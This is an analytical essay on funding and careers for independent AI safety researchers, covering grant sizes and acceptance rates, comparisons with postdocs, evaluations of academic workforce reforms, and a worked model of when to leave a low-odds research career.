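AI safety researchers who can't find an employer, or don't want one, can try to live on personal grants. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to its *May 2021* report, the fund meant the money to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI research.

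### What a grant has to cover

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists most of the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Grants for technical safety research or study most often lasted six months. The list includes 23 such six-month grants to individuals, ranging from about $4,500 to $70,000, with a median of about $29,000, or $4,800 a month. The amounts vary partly because fund managers considered what applicants had asked for and what similar work paid where the applicants lived.

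Managers often aimed to pay grantees, particularly new ones, 70% of what they could earn in industry. They wanted to keep good researchers from going to companies without attracting people who mainly wanted money with little supervision. When a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic salaries instead, a manager answered that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a grant can't provide.

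Grantees also have to pay for many things that an employer would normally cover. The fund provided no health insurance, office or administrative support, and grantees handled their own taxes. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover these costs. Suppose a researcher who could earn $150,000 in industry gets a grant of $105,000 a year, with nothing added for these costs. By Habryka's estimate, that is worth about as much as an employee's salary of $75,000 to $87,500. Some researchers also need money for computing, though sometimes only a little. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $1,500 grant that paid for rented processors and led to a published paper.

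John Wentworth, a former data scientist, argues for independent alignment research in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He expected to make about $90,000 that year, chose his own research questions and spent about a day on each grant application, though an application depends on earlier work. In Wentworth's summary of Habryka's view, applicants usually need a recommendation from someone the managers trust, public writing that shows they understand the problem, or an unusually clear application. Wentworth quit his job in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later.

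### Funding since 2022

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. It accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those that managers rejected at first glance. These figures include grants for organizations, events and research on pandemics, so they don't measure the odds of acceptance for independent AI safety researchers. Over the following 11 months, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. It received about 75 applications a month in both periods, but its payments fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000.

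The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had funded such projects generously until it collapsed in late 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund then raised its standard for grants. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, according to its own ratings. In mid-2023 it put on hold about 40% of the grants that did meet the standard. One applicant reported hearing nothing for about four months. According to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), grantmakers who had long complained of too few good projects now had too little money, and they saw much less reason to fund training for beginners. A researcher whose grant ended that summer therefore had worse prospects than one whose grant had ended a year earlier, even if their work was equally good.

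Individuals can still get grants after the fund's closure in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding process that accepts individuals. Lightcone Commons expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. The rest of the Long-Term Future Fund's money was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which had about $1 million at its launch. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be under $150,000. At the earlier median of $29,000, $1 million would pay for about 35 half-year grants if the new fund spent it on nothing else.

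Other funders mostly support larger projects or a wider range of subjects. The Alignment Project, created by the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million and typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. "Independent" here means outside the leading AI companies, so university teams qualify. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 2025 and 2026 grants of $5,000 to $100,000, mostly to organizations and projects. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that its program, which covers all fields, funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%. No funder appears to have published a recent acceptance rate for independent AI safety researchers.

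### Living from one grant to the next

A grantee who wants to continue generally has to apply again. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. Alexander Turner received a series of grants from 2020 onward. Habryka, who evaluated them, doubted the direction of Turner's research but kept recommending him because the work was good and had produced more insight than he had expected. Managers can therefore reward a longer record, so one bad period should do less damage than in the earlier simulation of short contracts.

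It is unknown how many people have lived on successive grants. Bergal and colleagues' list names 14 people more than once. Five of them (Smith, Turner, Max Kaufmann, Lucius Bushnaq and Amrita Nair) were funded each time for their own safety research or study. The other nine received at least one grant for something else, such as a PhD, an event or a training program. Five is a minimum, because many grantees are anonymous and the list covers only 16 months, too short a time for someone with a one-year grant to need another. EA Funds' *Grants Database* contains 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across all of its funds, but nobody appears to have published a count of repeat recipients.

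Even a good chance of renewal leaves a lot of uncertainty. If each application for another six months succeeded 70% of the time, only about a third of grantees would get through two years without a gap. Gaps also reduce income. Someone who gets $29,000 for six months and then waits two months for the next grant averages $3,600 a month instead of $4,800.

### The comparison with a postdoc

Independent researchers and postdocs both do temporary research work in the hope of getting a better position. The table compares their conditions. Two of the postdoc figures are for biomedical PhDs.

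| | Personal grant | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Often six months, sometimes a year or more | Usually several years; an average of 4.5 of the first eight years after the PhD |
| Supervision | None, unless the researcher finds a mentor | A senior scientist |
| Employment rights | Few, because the researcher is self-employed | Usually those of an employee on a fixed-term contract |
| Credentials | Papers, online posts and contacts | Papers, a university affiliation and a reference |
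| Chance of a permanent post | Unknown | 21% in tenured or tenure-track research jobs ten years after the PhD |

Postdocs also seem to earn more. New computer science PhDs who start a postdoc expect a median of $70,000 a year, while a grant of $4,800 a month comes to about $58,000 a year, before the extra costs of self-employment. The grant figures are a few years older and include people without doctorates, so the difference for equally qualified people may be smaller.

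Unlike a professor, a grant fund gets no labor from the people it pays, so its managers have no reason to prolong an unpromising career. But nobody has much reason to teach the grantee either, or to keep them employed through a difficult period.

The lack of supervision also affects later job prospects, because AI safety employers rely on recommendations from people who have worked with a candidate. A researcher who has spent a year alone may have no one to recommend them, while a postdoc at least has a supervisor. However, employers also want people who can choose their own research questions, and a successful independent project shows this ability more clearly than work in a professor's laboratory.

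### Some grantees' careers

rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from a city in southern Japan. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and supported himself for much of that time with part-time work. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. He settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay for social insurance and save for periods without funding. Spread over the whole year, nine months at that rate comes to $3,750 a month.

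His results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, rejected him. A research camp in Toronto accepted him, but he couldn't find money to live on while he attended. In March 2020 he announced that he was leaving for software work. He thought his biggest strategic mistake had been to pursue results and jobs from the start instead of first learning the basics of machine learning. Months of study had not made up for his lack of advanced training, and he knew few researchers well enough for them to vouch for him. He also missed the satisfaction of software development, where he could tell whether something worked.

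He seems to have returned to the field in a different role. In his profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he refers to projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, a nonprofit that administers grants for AI safety projects.

Other grantees did better. Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who had a six-month grant of $20,000, worked on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on this method, but he did not name them. A senior researcher told him that Anthropic's own study was much more valuable than the independent work, so the hiring is better evidence that the grants helped careers than that they advanced the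 science. Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 for safety research and $50,000 to try out a recruitment program in 2022, and later founded Apollo Research.

A single case can show how a career ended or continued, but not how often that happens or what a different kind of support would have done. A supervisor might have noticed rmoehn's gaps in machine learning within a month, or he might have disliked research in a PhD program too. The successes are probably not typical, since Zhang and colleagues chose them as highlights and warn that such grants are unlikely to represent the average one. In 2023 the fund's managers said they were evaluating what had happened to recipients of training grants, but they had no results to publish.

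### Why funders keep grants short

Funders have trouble predicting who will do good research, and a short grant lets them find out cheaply. Nair received $1,000 in 2022 for three months of study, partly to see whether the work suited her, and then $5,000 for a project in 2023. Kaufmann's grants grew from $7,000 to $20,000 and then $45,000 within a year.

Suppose that two of every ten newcomers are well suited to research and that each newcomer costs $80,000 a year. Supporting all ten for two years costs $1.6 million, or $800,000 for each well-suited researcher. If the funder instead gives everyone six months and extends only those two to two years, it gets the same researchers for $640,000. If six months is too short to judge them well and the funder mistakenly drops one of the two, it spends $520,000 for one researcher, which is still less than $800,000. Mistakes therefore have to be common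 before long grants become cheaper for the funder. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on the dropped researcher, and these figures don't include it.

Funders may also be unable to promise longer grants. In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had about $993,000 in reserve, after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring. A fund in that position could hardly commit to many two-year stipends.

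However, short grants take up fund managers' time. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* counted 135 AI safety grants by the fund in 2022, with a median of $19,000, and 53 by Open Philanthropy, with a median of $239,000. They suggested that a $10,000 grant to an individual might take about as much administrative work as a $1 million grant to a well-known organization. Supporting a researcher for two years through half-year grants also requires four decisions instead of one. The commenter proposed that independent researchers form organizations, which would save funders work and make the researchers easier to trust. Another reader objected that people usually need money before they can start an organization, and that being known to grantmakers matters more.

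### Independent research or graduate study

One critic thought the fund was too wary of independent research. The critic argued that a PhD can also waste talent and make people miserable, and takes five to ten times as long. A fund manager replied that the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. A student who quits a six-year PhD after one year has spent twice as long as a six-month grant lasts, not twelve times as long. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, and believed the fund supported far more independent researchers than graduate students. But he thought independent research was a trap for some people. The critic suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money.

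Wentworth argues for independence mainly because alignment has no settled methods. Newcomers who bring ideas from other subjects can therefore contribute something established researchers have missed, but a supervisor might steer them back toward familiar problems. His advice is mostly for people who already have roughly graduate-level technical skills, though he never went to graduate school himself. Rmoehn lacked much of that background, which a master's degree or PhD might have provided.

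A PhD also provides some protection against failure. A machine learning researcher who finishes a doctorate but gets no safety job can usually find well-paid work in industry, whereas someone who spends two years on grants ends up with no degree and perhaps no employer to give a reference. An experienced engineer needs this protection much less and would have to give up several years of high pay to get it.

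Some managers preferred that researchers work at safety organizations. Thomas Larsen recommended a six-month grant of $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study the internal workings of an AI model, but encouraged him to apply to these organizations as well. Larsen thought people were generally more productive in an organization than alone. He supported the grant because the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one.

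## Reforms of the research workforce and their results

Universities, funders and governments have tried to change almost every part of the academic system, from what students know when they enroll to how long a grant lasts. Researchers have tested a few of these reforms against a comparison group of similar people. For most of the others, the only evidence is figures from before and after the reform, which also reflect budgets, the job market and other changes at the time.

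| What the reform changes | Example | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Placement records for chemistry students | Randomized comparison |
| Training | The NIH's BEST program | Participants and non-participants |
| Early independence | K99/R00 and other career awards | Winners and rejected applicants |
| Early independence | Priority for early-stage investigators | Before and after |
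| Price of trainees | Higher stipends, union contracts | Before and after |
| Time in temporary jobs | Germany's fixed-term contract law | Before and after |
| Concentration of grants | The NIH's 2017 cap | None, because the NIH withdrew it |
| Selection | Partial lotteries | Mostly before and after |
| Length of funding | Howard Hughes appointments | Matched scientists |

### Information and career training

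When Ganguli and colleagues emailed placement records to chemistry students, the students lowered their estimates of their own chances a little but were no less likely to take a postdoc. Such records might have more effect if people could read them before enrolling. In 2017, nine US research universities and a cancer center promised to publish the career outcomes of their life science PhDs and postdocs. No study appears to have measured whether this changed who enrolled.

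After a 2012 report found that most biomedical PhD graduates ended up working outside academia, the NIH also paid universities to prepare students for those careers. Its Broadening Experiences in Scientific Training (BEST) program gave 17 universities nonrenewable five-year grants, according to *Using data to make the case for program resources and sustainability*. The universities used the money for workshops, career panels, site visits and internships. Many professors worried that these activities would take students away from the laboratory.

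In *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development*, Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues (2021) examined whether professional development delayed PhD students or reduced their publications at ten universities. Among 1,742 students, those who took part finished their PhDs an average of 1.6 months sooner than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 months sooner to half a month later. They published about as many papers as other students. Students who did internships also took no longer to graduate.

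However, students chose whether to take part, and well-organized students may be more likely to sign up. If they would have finished four months early anyway and the activities delayed them by 2.4 months, the data would look the same. Brandt and colleagues doubt that such differences explain their results, because so many students used the activities, but they had little information about the students beforehand. The study is fairly good evidence that career training does little harm, but it doesn't show whether BEST worked, because it measured time to degree and papers, not the jobs people got.

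### Awards for early independence

The NIH created the K99/R00 award in 2006 to help postdocs become professors sooner. It pays for up to two years of supervised research, and then up to three years of independent research if the winner gets a tenure-track or similar job. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* puts the cost at up to about $250 million a year for about 230 new awards, or about $1.1 million each.

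*Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) followed people who applied for this NIH award at the NCI between 2007 and 2017. It compared winners with two groups of rejected applicants and with winners of the F32, a fellowship for people earlier in their postdocs. The table shows what each group had done by the end of 2022.

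| Group | Applied for an NIH research project grant | Won an R01 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| K99/R00 winners | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Rejected after reviewers discussed the application | 55.9% | 32.4% |
| Rejected without discussion | 47.7% | 18.6% |
| F32 winners | 38.1% | 20.7% |

Postdocs usually can't apply for research project grants, so the first column roughly measures who got an independent job. If the applicants whom reviewers discussed but rejected had applied for grants as often as the winners, and kept their own success rate, about 52% would have won an R01, closing almost 60% of the gap. Most of the winners' advantage therefore seems to come from getting a job that let them apply.

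K99/R00 winners were twice as likely to get an R01 as rejected applicants whose applications reviewers had discussed, but the two groups were not equally good to begin with. Reviewers usually discuss about half of the applications, so the rejected group includes people well below the cutoff. *The impact of individual mentored career development (K) awards* made a fairer comparison for three other NIH career awards by comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed funding and matching the two groups on their characteristics. Winners of those awards were 24.1% more likely to get a first independent NIH grant. The awards are for different kinds of researchers, but the smaller difference suggests that selection explains much of the K99/R00 winners' lead.

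The award did not achieve its original purpose of making scientists independent sooner. Winners who got an R01 did so an average of ten years after the PhD, the same as the F32 winners and the better group of rejected applicants. This comparison may slightly understate the award's benefit, because any slower scientists who would never have won an R01 without it would raise the winners' average. The NIH later shortened the period in which postdocs could apply from five years to four, and in early internal figures, winners got R01s about a year sooner. Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless suggested extending the period to six years, because many scientists said they had missed the deadline. The cancer institute's version of the award now allows six, according to Manusights' guide *Applying for an NIH K99/R00 award*.

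Of the K99 winners who answered a survey, 95% said the award had helped them compete for an independent job. But if a department has one vacancy, an award changes who fills it without creating another. The money could persuade some universities to add a post, but the comparison can't show how often this happens. The NIH has expanded its career awards, and a growing share of first-time R01 winners have held one, so candidates may increasingly need an award just to keep up with their rivals. The institutions with the most NIH money trained the most K99 winners and hired the most of them as professors, so the award may also strengthen institutions that were already ahead.

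### Priority for new investigators

The NIH also gives new scientists an advantage when they apply for ordinary grants. In an early pilot, it added a checkbox for new investigators to the R01 form so that reviewers would judge them differently. New investigators then succeeded about as often as established scientists, at around 19%, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. The NIH later went further, asking reviewers to be lenient and funding early-stage investigators whose scores would have been too weak for other applicants. Early-stage investigators are people within ten years of their final degree or clinical training who have not yet won a major NIH grant. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* points out that the NIH made these changes without first investigating why young applicants did worse.

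Equalizing success rates between younger and older applicants would have a limited effect. Daniels calculated that if applicants aged 45 or younger had succeeded as often as older ones, they would have won almost 1,000 more grants over ten years, or about 100 a year. For comparison, the NIH supported 1,587 early-stage investigators in 2023 (NIH, 2026).

The long rise in the age at which scientists win their first R01 seems to have slowed or stopped. NIH (2026) reports a median of about 42 in every year from 2021 to 2025, close to the 2005 average of 42.9, although medians and averages are not quite comparable. *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* (Kwon) describes a study that found a long decline in grant holders under 46 and signs that the NIH's efforts were beginning to work. The priority policy may have contributed, but larger budgets and changes in the age at which universities hire professors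 could have had the same effect, and there is no comparison group with which to separate these causes.

Some institutes have created awards that fund a laboratory's overall research program instead of one project. The NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences supported 313 early-stage investigators in 2023, and 272 of them received an award of this kind (NIGMS, 2024). A scientist with such an award can drop a failing idea without applying for new money.

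### The price of trainees

Laboratories rely on trainees partly because trainees are paid little, so raising trainee pay should make permanent staff more attractive. In the earlier example, a four-year postdoc cost $80,000 per productive year and a staff scientist $100,000. If the postdoc's yearly cost rises from $60,000 to $75,000, the two cost the same per productive year.

A laboratory with a fixed budget of $600,000 could then afford eight postdocs instead of ten. Whether this is a failure depends on the reform's aim. The two people who don't get a place lose a job they wanted, but they may avoid several years of waiting for a professorship. Better pay could also attract more applicants, since those who never became professors would at least have earned more as postdocs. The number of applicants per place would then rise even as the number of postdocs fell.

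The NIH announced significant increases in graduate and postdoc stipends in response to an advisory committee, according to *Applied research won’t flourish without basic science*. No evaluation appears to have measured the effect on the number of positions. Unions have also raised pay. In late 2022, 48,000 academic workers at the University of California went on strike and won large raises, and some departments reportedly planned to admit fewer PhD students because their grants had not grown to match. Later admissions figures don't show the effect of the raises alone, because federal grant cuts in 2025 also reduced the number of places. A convincing study would use data from before the cuts to compare laboratories that had to pay more with similar ones that did not.

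### Time limits and permanent posts

A German law from 2007 limits how long universities can employ researchers on fixed-term contracts as part of their training, normally to six years before the doctorate and six after it. The law was meant to stop universities from keeping people in temporary jobs indefinitely, but it does not require them to create permanent ones. A researcher who reaches the limit can often continue only on a contract tied to outside project money. Under a 2016 amendment, the length of a contract should suit the qualification the person is working toward, but contracts are still short, as in the typical institute described earlier.

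A time limit shortens the queue but does not raise the share of entrants who win a post. Suppose again that 300 new people enter each year to compete for 100 posts, and that those who fail keep trying until they reach the limit. The queue settles at about 1,280 people if they may try five times and about 545 if they may try twice, but one entrant in three succeeds either way. The stricter limit saves the losers years of waiting, but it also removes people who might have won on their third attempt and favors those whose talent shows early.

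Staff-scientist awards are meant to add stable jobs. One National Cancer Institute grant pays the salaries of experienced researchers who do not lead laboratories. Their jobs depend less on one professor's next grant, but the funding still lasts only as long as the institute renews it. There is no good evidence yet on whether these awards create jobs or mostly pay people whom laboratories would have kept anyway.

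### Spreading the money

In May 2017 the NIH announced that it would limit the support any one scientist could receive. The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers* explains that the agency planned to score each grant by type and cap each scientist's total at 21 points, equal to three standard R01s. The NIH expected the cap to pay for about 1,600 new awards to early-career scientists and those struggling to keep their laboratories open.

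Senior scientists objected, and the NIH withdrew the cap a month later. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* criticizes the withdrawal but calls the cap modest. The 1,600 awards would have been about 3% of the nearly 50,000 grants the agency supported. Because the cap counted grants and not dollars, it would have affected only about a fifth of the scientists with more than $1 million a year in NIH research grants. The agency replaced the cap with a plan to fund up to 2,000 more investigators over five years, without taking grants away from anyone. That December it changed course again and decided to help scientists at risk of losing their laboratories, regardless of age.

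The number of NIH-funded investigators grew by 26.1% between 2016 and 2024 even without a cap, then fell by 4.0% in 2025, according to a Yale study reported in CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. Budget growth probably explains much of the increase. The decline followed a change in how the agency pays for grants, which had a large effect on the workforce although it was not intended as a workforce reform.

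The NIH normally pays for a grant one year at a time. In the summer of 2025 it began paying for many new grants in full at the start. The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* reports that half of the awards remaining that year had to follow the new rule. Suppose an agency has $8 million a year and makes four-year grants of $500,000 a year. It can support 16 grants at once and start four each year. If it switches entirely to upfront payment, it owes $6 million for old grants in the first year, so it can start only one new grant. It can start two in the second year, three in the third and four again in the fourth. The loss is temporary, but people who need their first grant during those three years compete for half as many awards.

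The federal figures follow this pattern. NIH (2026) reports that spending on research project grants rose by 3% in 2025 while the number of new awards fell. The number of scientists who won R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% for early-stage investigators and from 27% to 20% for established ones, partly because applications increased. The priority policy seems to have kept the early-stage rate within one percentage point of the established rate, but it could not protect early-stage investigators from the shortage of awards. Established investigators were also more likely to have another grant to rely on.

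ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026) says the president's 2027 budget would extend upfront payment to all new awards. ACT for NIH campaigns for the agency's funding, so it has reason to stress the damage. Upfront payment does benefit researchers who win awards, because the money can't easily be taken back in a later budget cut.

### Choosing by lot

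Panels have trouble separating applicants near the cutoff, and several funders now use lotteries to help choose whom to fund. The Swiss National Science Foundation breaks ties by lottery when reviewers cannot distinguish applications close to the funding line. The British Academy has gone further with its small research grants, selecting the winners at random from all applications that meet a quality standard. In a program for daring ideas, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation had a jury choose some projects and then drew others by lot from the remaining good ones.

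The loss of quality from a lottery depends on how many applicants it includes. Suppose a funder can support 15% of applicants, panel scores have a reliability of 0.50, and scores and true quality are normally distributed.

| Method | Average quality of winners, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Fund the top 15% by score | 1.10 |
| Fund the top 10%, then draw from the next 10% | 1.07 |
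| Draw all winners from the top 45% | 0.62 |

A tie-breaking draw like the Swiss one therefore sacrifices almost no quality and saves reviewers from arguing over differences they can't measure. A wide draw lowers quality much more, and a funder would have to make up for the loss by reducing the effort spent on proposals, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model, or by funding ideas that panels tend to undervalue.

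The British Academy reported a more varied group of applicants and winners after it introduced the lottery. The lottery may have removed biases in choosing among the good applications, or publicity about it may have encouraged new people to apply. The Volkswagen design is more informative, because the foundation can compare the jury's choices with projects chosen by chance. Any funder that draws lots can also measure how a grant affects a career by comparing the winners and losers of the draw, who differ only by luck. There is still little such evidence on later careers. A lottery does not create more posts, though it may make rejection easier to accept.

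### Longer and more tolerant funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change projects freely, and its first review is lenient. If it doesn't renew someone, it funds them for two more years so that they can look for other money without closing their laboratory. An NIH R01 grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew if the project fails.

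Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes scientists in publications, NIH funding and other characteristics, because they had no list of runners-up or continuous scores that would have let them compare appointees with near misses. They estimated that the appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also took up newer topics and changed topics more.

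The appointment also led to 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before. Because the total number of papers rose by 39%, the share that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became major successes rose by about 40%. Azoulay and colleagues regard the additional flops as a sign that people took more risks, but the change in topics is better evidence of this.

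Prestige probably explains only part of the result. In the earlier study of Howard Hughes appointments, prestige raised citations to existing papers by 12%. If the number of papers above a citation threshold falls with the square of the threshold, 12% more citations would put about 25% more papers above it, well short of 96%. Money is harder to rule out because the institute's research budgets are generous. The institute may also have recognized promise that publication records did not reveal. The study supports long, flexible funding for scientists who have proved themselves, but most of the scientists in it were close to tenure when appointed, so it provides little evidence about beginners.

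### Matching proposals in AI safety

AI safety has few permanent posts or government training grants to reform, so most proposals concern how programs treat applicants and fellows. One applicant collected rejection letters from more than 20 AI safety organizations. Almost all encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which may not help someone who has already taken its courses. Some programs do more. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington, with expenses paid, and puts them on lists for employers.

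In the Dutch grant study, narrow losers often stopped applying although they were about as good as the winners, which is a reason to tell rejected applicants when they came close. Encouraging everyone to reapply, however, could lengthen the queue of applicants. The chemistry experiment suggests that a letter alone may change few people's plans. Programs could test this by randomly sending rejected applicants one of two letters. With 2,000 applicants split evenly, a program would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reapplications from 40% to about 46%. Some employers avoid individual feedback because it takes time and could create legal problems, but they could still describe what strong applicants did.

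Others have proposed that programs refer good applicants to one another or share a pool of candidates. A shared database is in development but was not public by September 2026. A common application would save applicants many of the hours they spend applying to several programs. But if programs also shared scores, they would be more likely to all reject the same good applicant. An applicant with an independent 30% chance at each of five programs has an 83% chance of getting into at least one. If all five rely on the same rating, the chance falls to 30%. Programs could avoid this by sharing applications but keeping their scores private until they have made their own decisions. Privacy law may limit what they can share, and it is unclear whether they trust one another's judgment. The academic evidence is only a partial guide because it comes from funders that mostly selected separately.

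According to MATS, the standard mentor evaluation that some employers want could cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. The Norwegian funders' records suggest caution about relying on one person's opinion. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, adding a second independent rating raises the reliability to 0.40. Mentor ratings might be considerably more reliable, since a mentor who has worked with someone for three months should know more than a reviewer who has read one proposal. As the K99/R00 suggests, a good evaluation could also help one fellow beat another without creating a job, unless employers are leaving posts empty because they can't tell whom to trust. Some AI safety employers do seem to be leaving posts empty for that reason, which makes the proposal more promising than a new academic prize would be.

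Four-week work trials would let employers see more people, but the Howard Hughes study suggests giving researchers longer support and more tolerance of failure. An employer could do both by using the trial to choose people and then giving them long contracts. A series of short trials would be closer to the German system of temporary contracts. Trials also favor people who can take a month away from work, which may require an experienced engineer to give up more than a student. No academic reform has tested a comparable hiring trial.

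BEST is the closest precedent for tracks that prepare people for jobs outside research. It suggests that programs could add some career training without much loss of research, but a week of training would take up 8% of a twelve-week fellowship, compared with a negligible part of a six-year PhD. Separate tracks avoid taking this time from research. MATS's interviewees recommended placing policy fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, where they would learn how decisions are made and meet possible employers. BEST's evaluators did not measure whether similar placements led to jobs, so AI safety programs would have to find out by recording where their fellows go and comparing them with applicants who did not get a place.

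## When to leave a research career with low odds

None of these reforms would give a post to every capable applicant, so many people have to decide for themselves when to stop trying. Economists call this a stopping problem. Another attempt takes time and means forgoing pay. It may succeed, and if it fails, the person still learns something about their chances. They should continue as long as the next attempt, including anything it might lead to, is worth more than the time and pay they would give up.

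### Why people should take career risks early

A risky career can be worth trying even for someone who will probably leave it. Suppose a safe job pays $100,000 a year, while a risky career pays either $140,000 or $60,000, with equal chances, and a person needs a year to find out which. The two careers pay the same on average. But someone who tries the risky one can stay if it pays $140,000 and switch to the safe job if it doesn't, so from the second year on they earn $120,000 on average. With 30 years left to work, the trial is worth about $580,000, and with five years left, $80,000. If the trial year paid nothing, the person with 30 years left would still gain about $480,000 on average, but the person with five would lose $20,000.

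The economist William Johnson published a formal version of this argument in 1978. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “A Theory of Job Shopping”*, explains its two-period model, in which people can change occupations at no cost. They do best to start in the occupation where earnings vary most, and to leave if they earn less than average there. If earnings follow a normal distribution with the same average in both occupations, the expected gain in the second period is

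gain = 0.4 × standard deviation of earnings in the risky occupation × (1 − s)

Here s is how much less a person can expect to earn in the other occupation for every dollar they fall below average in the risky one. If failed researchers also tend to be weak engineers, s is high and a trial is worth less. Miller (1984), in *Job Matching and Occupational Choice*, also studied people who learn about an occupation by working in it. According to Heckman, Miller left out general ability and concentrated on how well a person suits a particular occupation. This makes s zero in the formula, which makes trying a risky career most attractive.

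The variation in Johnson's model comes from real differences in what people would earn, not from measurement error. A trial is therefore useful only if early results predict later ones. Three months of research with a mentor may show whether the work suits someone, but a narrow rejection by an unreliable panel shows very little.

Records of young American men support trying different jobs early in a career. *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* (1992) found that a typical worker had seven employers in his first ten years, and that raises from changing jobs accounted for at least a third of early wage growth. *Job Shopping Among Young Men* (Johnson, 1980) found that job changes in the first five years improved the match between workers and jobs, while changes in the next five reduced wages. Some of the later changes may have followed layoffs, so the wage losses don't show that moving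 late is always a mistake. Both studies covered ordinary jobs, which workers can try quickly. A trial of academic science can take ten years if it includes a PhD and a postdoc, whereas an AI safety fellowship takes a few months.

### A worked example

Suppose a quarter of the applicants to a field are strong and have a 20% chance of getting a post in each round. The rest have a 2% chance, and nobody knows which group they are in. The average chance is 6.5%. Each rejection makes it a little more likely that the applicant belongs to the weaker group:

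chance of being strong after k rejections = 0.25 × 0.8^k ÷ (0.25 × 0.8^k + 0.75 × 0.98^k)

Each attempt costs $4,000 in time and lost pay. A post is worth $100,000 more to the applicant than their outside option, counting enjoyment and anything else they value. An attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is above 4%.

| Rejections so far | Chance of being strong | Chance in the next round | Expected gain from the next attempt |
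|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.5% | $2,500 |
| 1 | 21% | 5.9% | $1,850 |
| 2 | 18% | 5.3% | $1,270 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.8% | $760 |
| 4 | 13% | 4.3% | $320 |
| 5 | 11% | 3.9% | −$60 |

The applicant should make up to five attempts and then stop. Further rejections can only lower the chance of success, so if a sixth attempt isn't worth making, later ones aren't either. This plan gives a 24% chance of a post and an expected gain of about $6,200. However, a third of strong applicants fail five times and leave a field that would have suited them.

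The best stopping point depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. If each attempt costs $6,000, the applicant should try only once. If it costs $2,000, they never need to stop, because even a weak applicant's 2% chance is worth $2,000. A student who applies at weekends can therefore be right to keep trying longer than an engineer with the same chances who gives up a salary to prepare.

By the fifth rejection, the applicant in the example has spent $20,000. That money should not affect the decision, because it is gone whether they continue or not. The rejections matter only as evidence about the next attempt's chance of success. Past years do matter if they changed what lies ahead. A student six months from finishing a PhD may be right to continue, even if they would not start the six-year degree again.

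### The value of feedback

A form rejection is weak evidence. In the example, the first one lowers the estimated chance that an applicant is strong from 25% to 21%. At a program that accepts 3% of strong applicants and 1% of weak ones, a rejection would hardly change the estimate. Several rejections may count for little more than one if every program objected to the same gap in the application.

A mentor who has worked with the applicant can tell them much more than a form rejection can. Suppose the mentor correctly recognizes both strong and weak applicants 80% of the time. If a first-time applicant gets a discouraging opinion, their chance of being strong falls to 8%, and their chance in the next round falls to 3.4%. It would take about seven form rejections to lower their chances as much. An encouraging opinion after five rejections would raise the next-round chance from 3.9% to 7.9%,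 enough to justify up to seven more attempts. For someone about to leave, the mentor's opinion is worth about $3,100, because there is a 26% chance that it will be encouraging. But if the mentor is right only 60% of the time, a discouraging opinion lowers the applicant's chances no more than two form rejections would.

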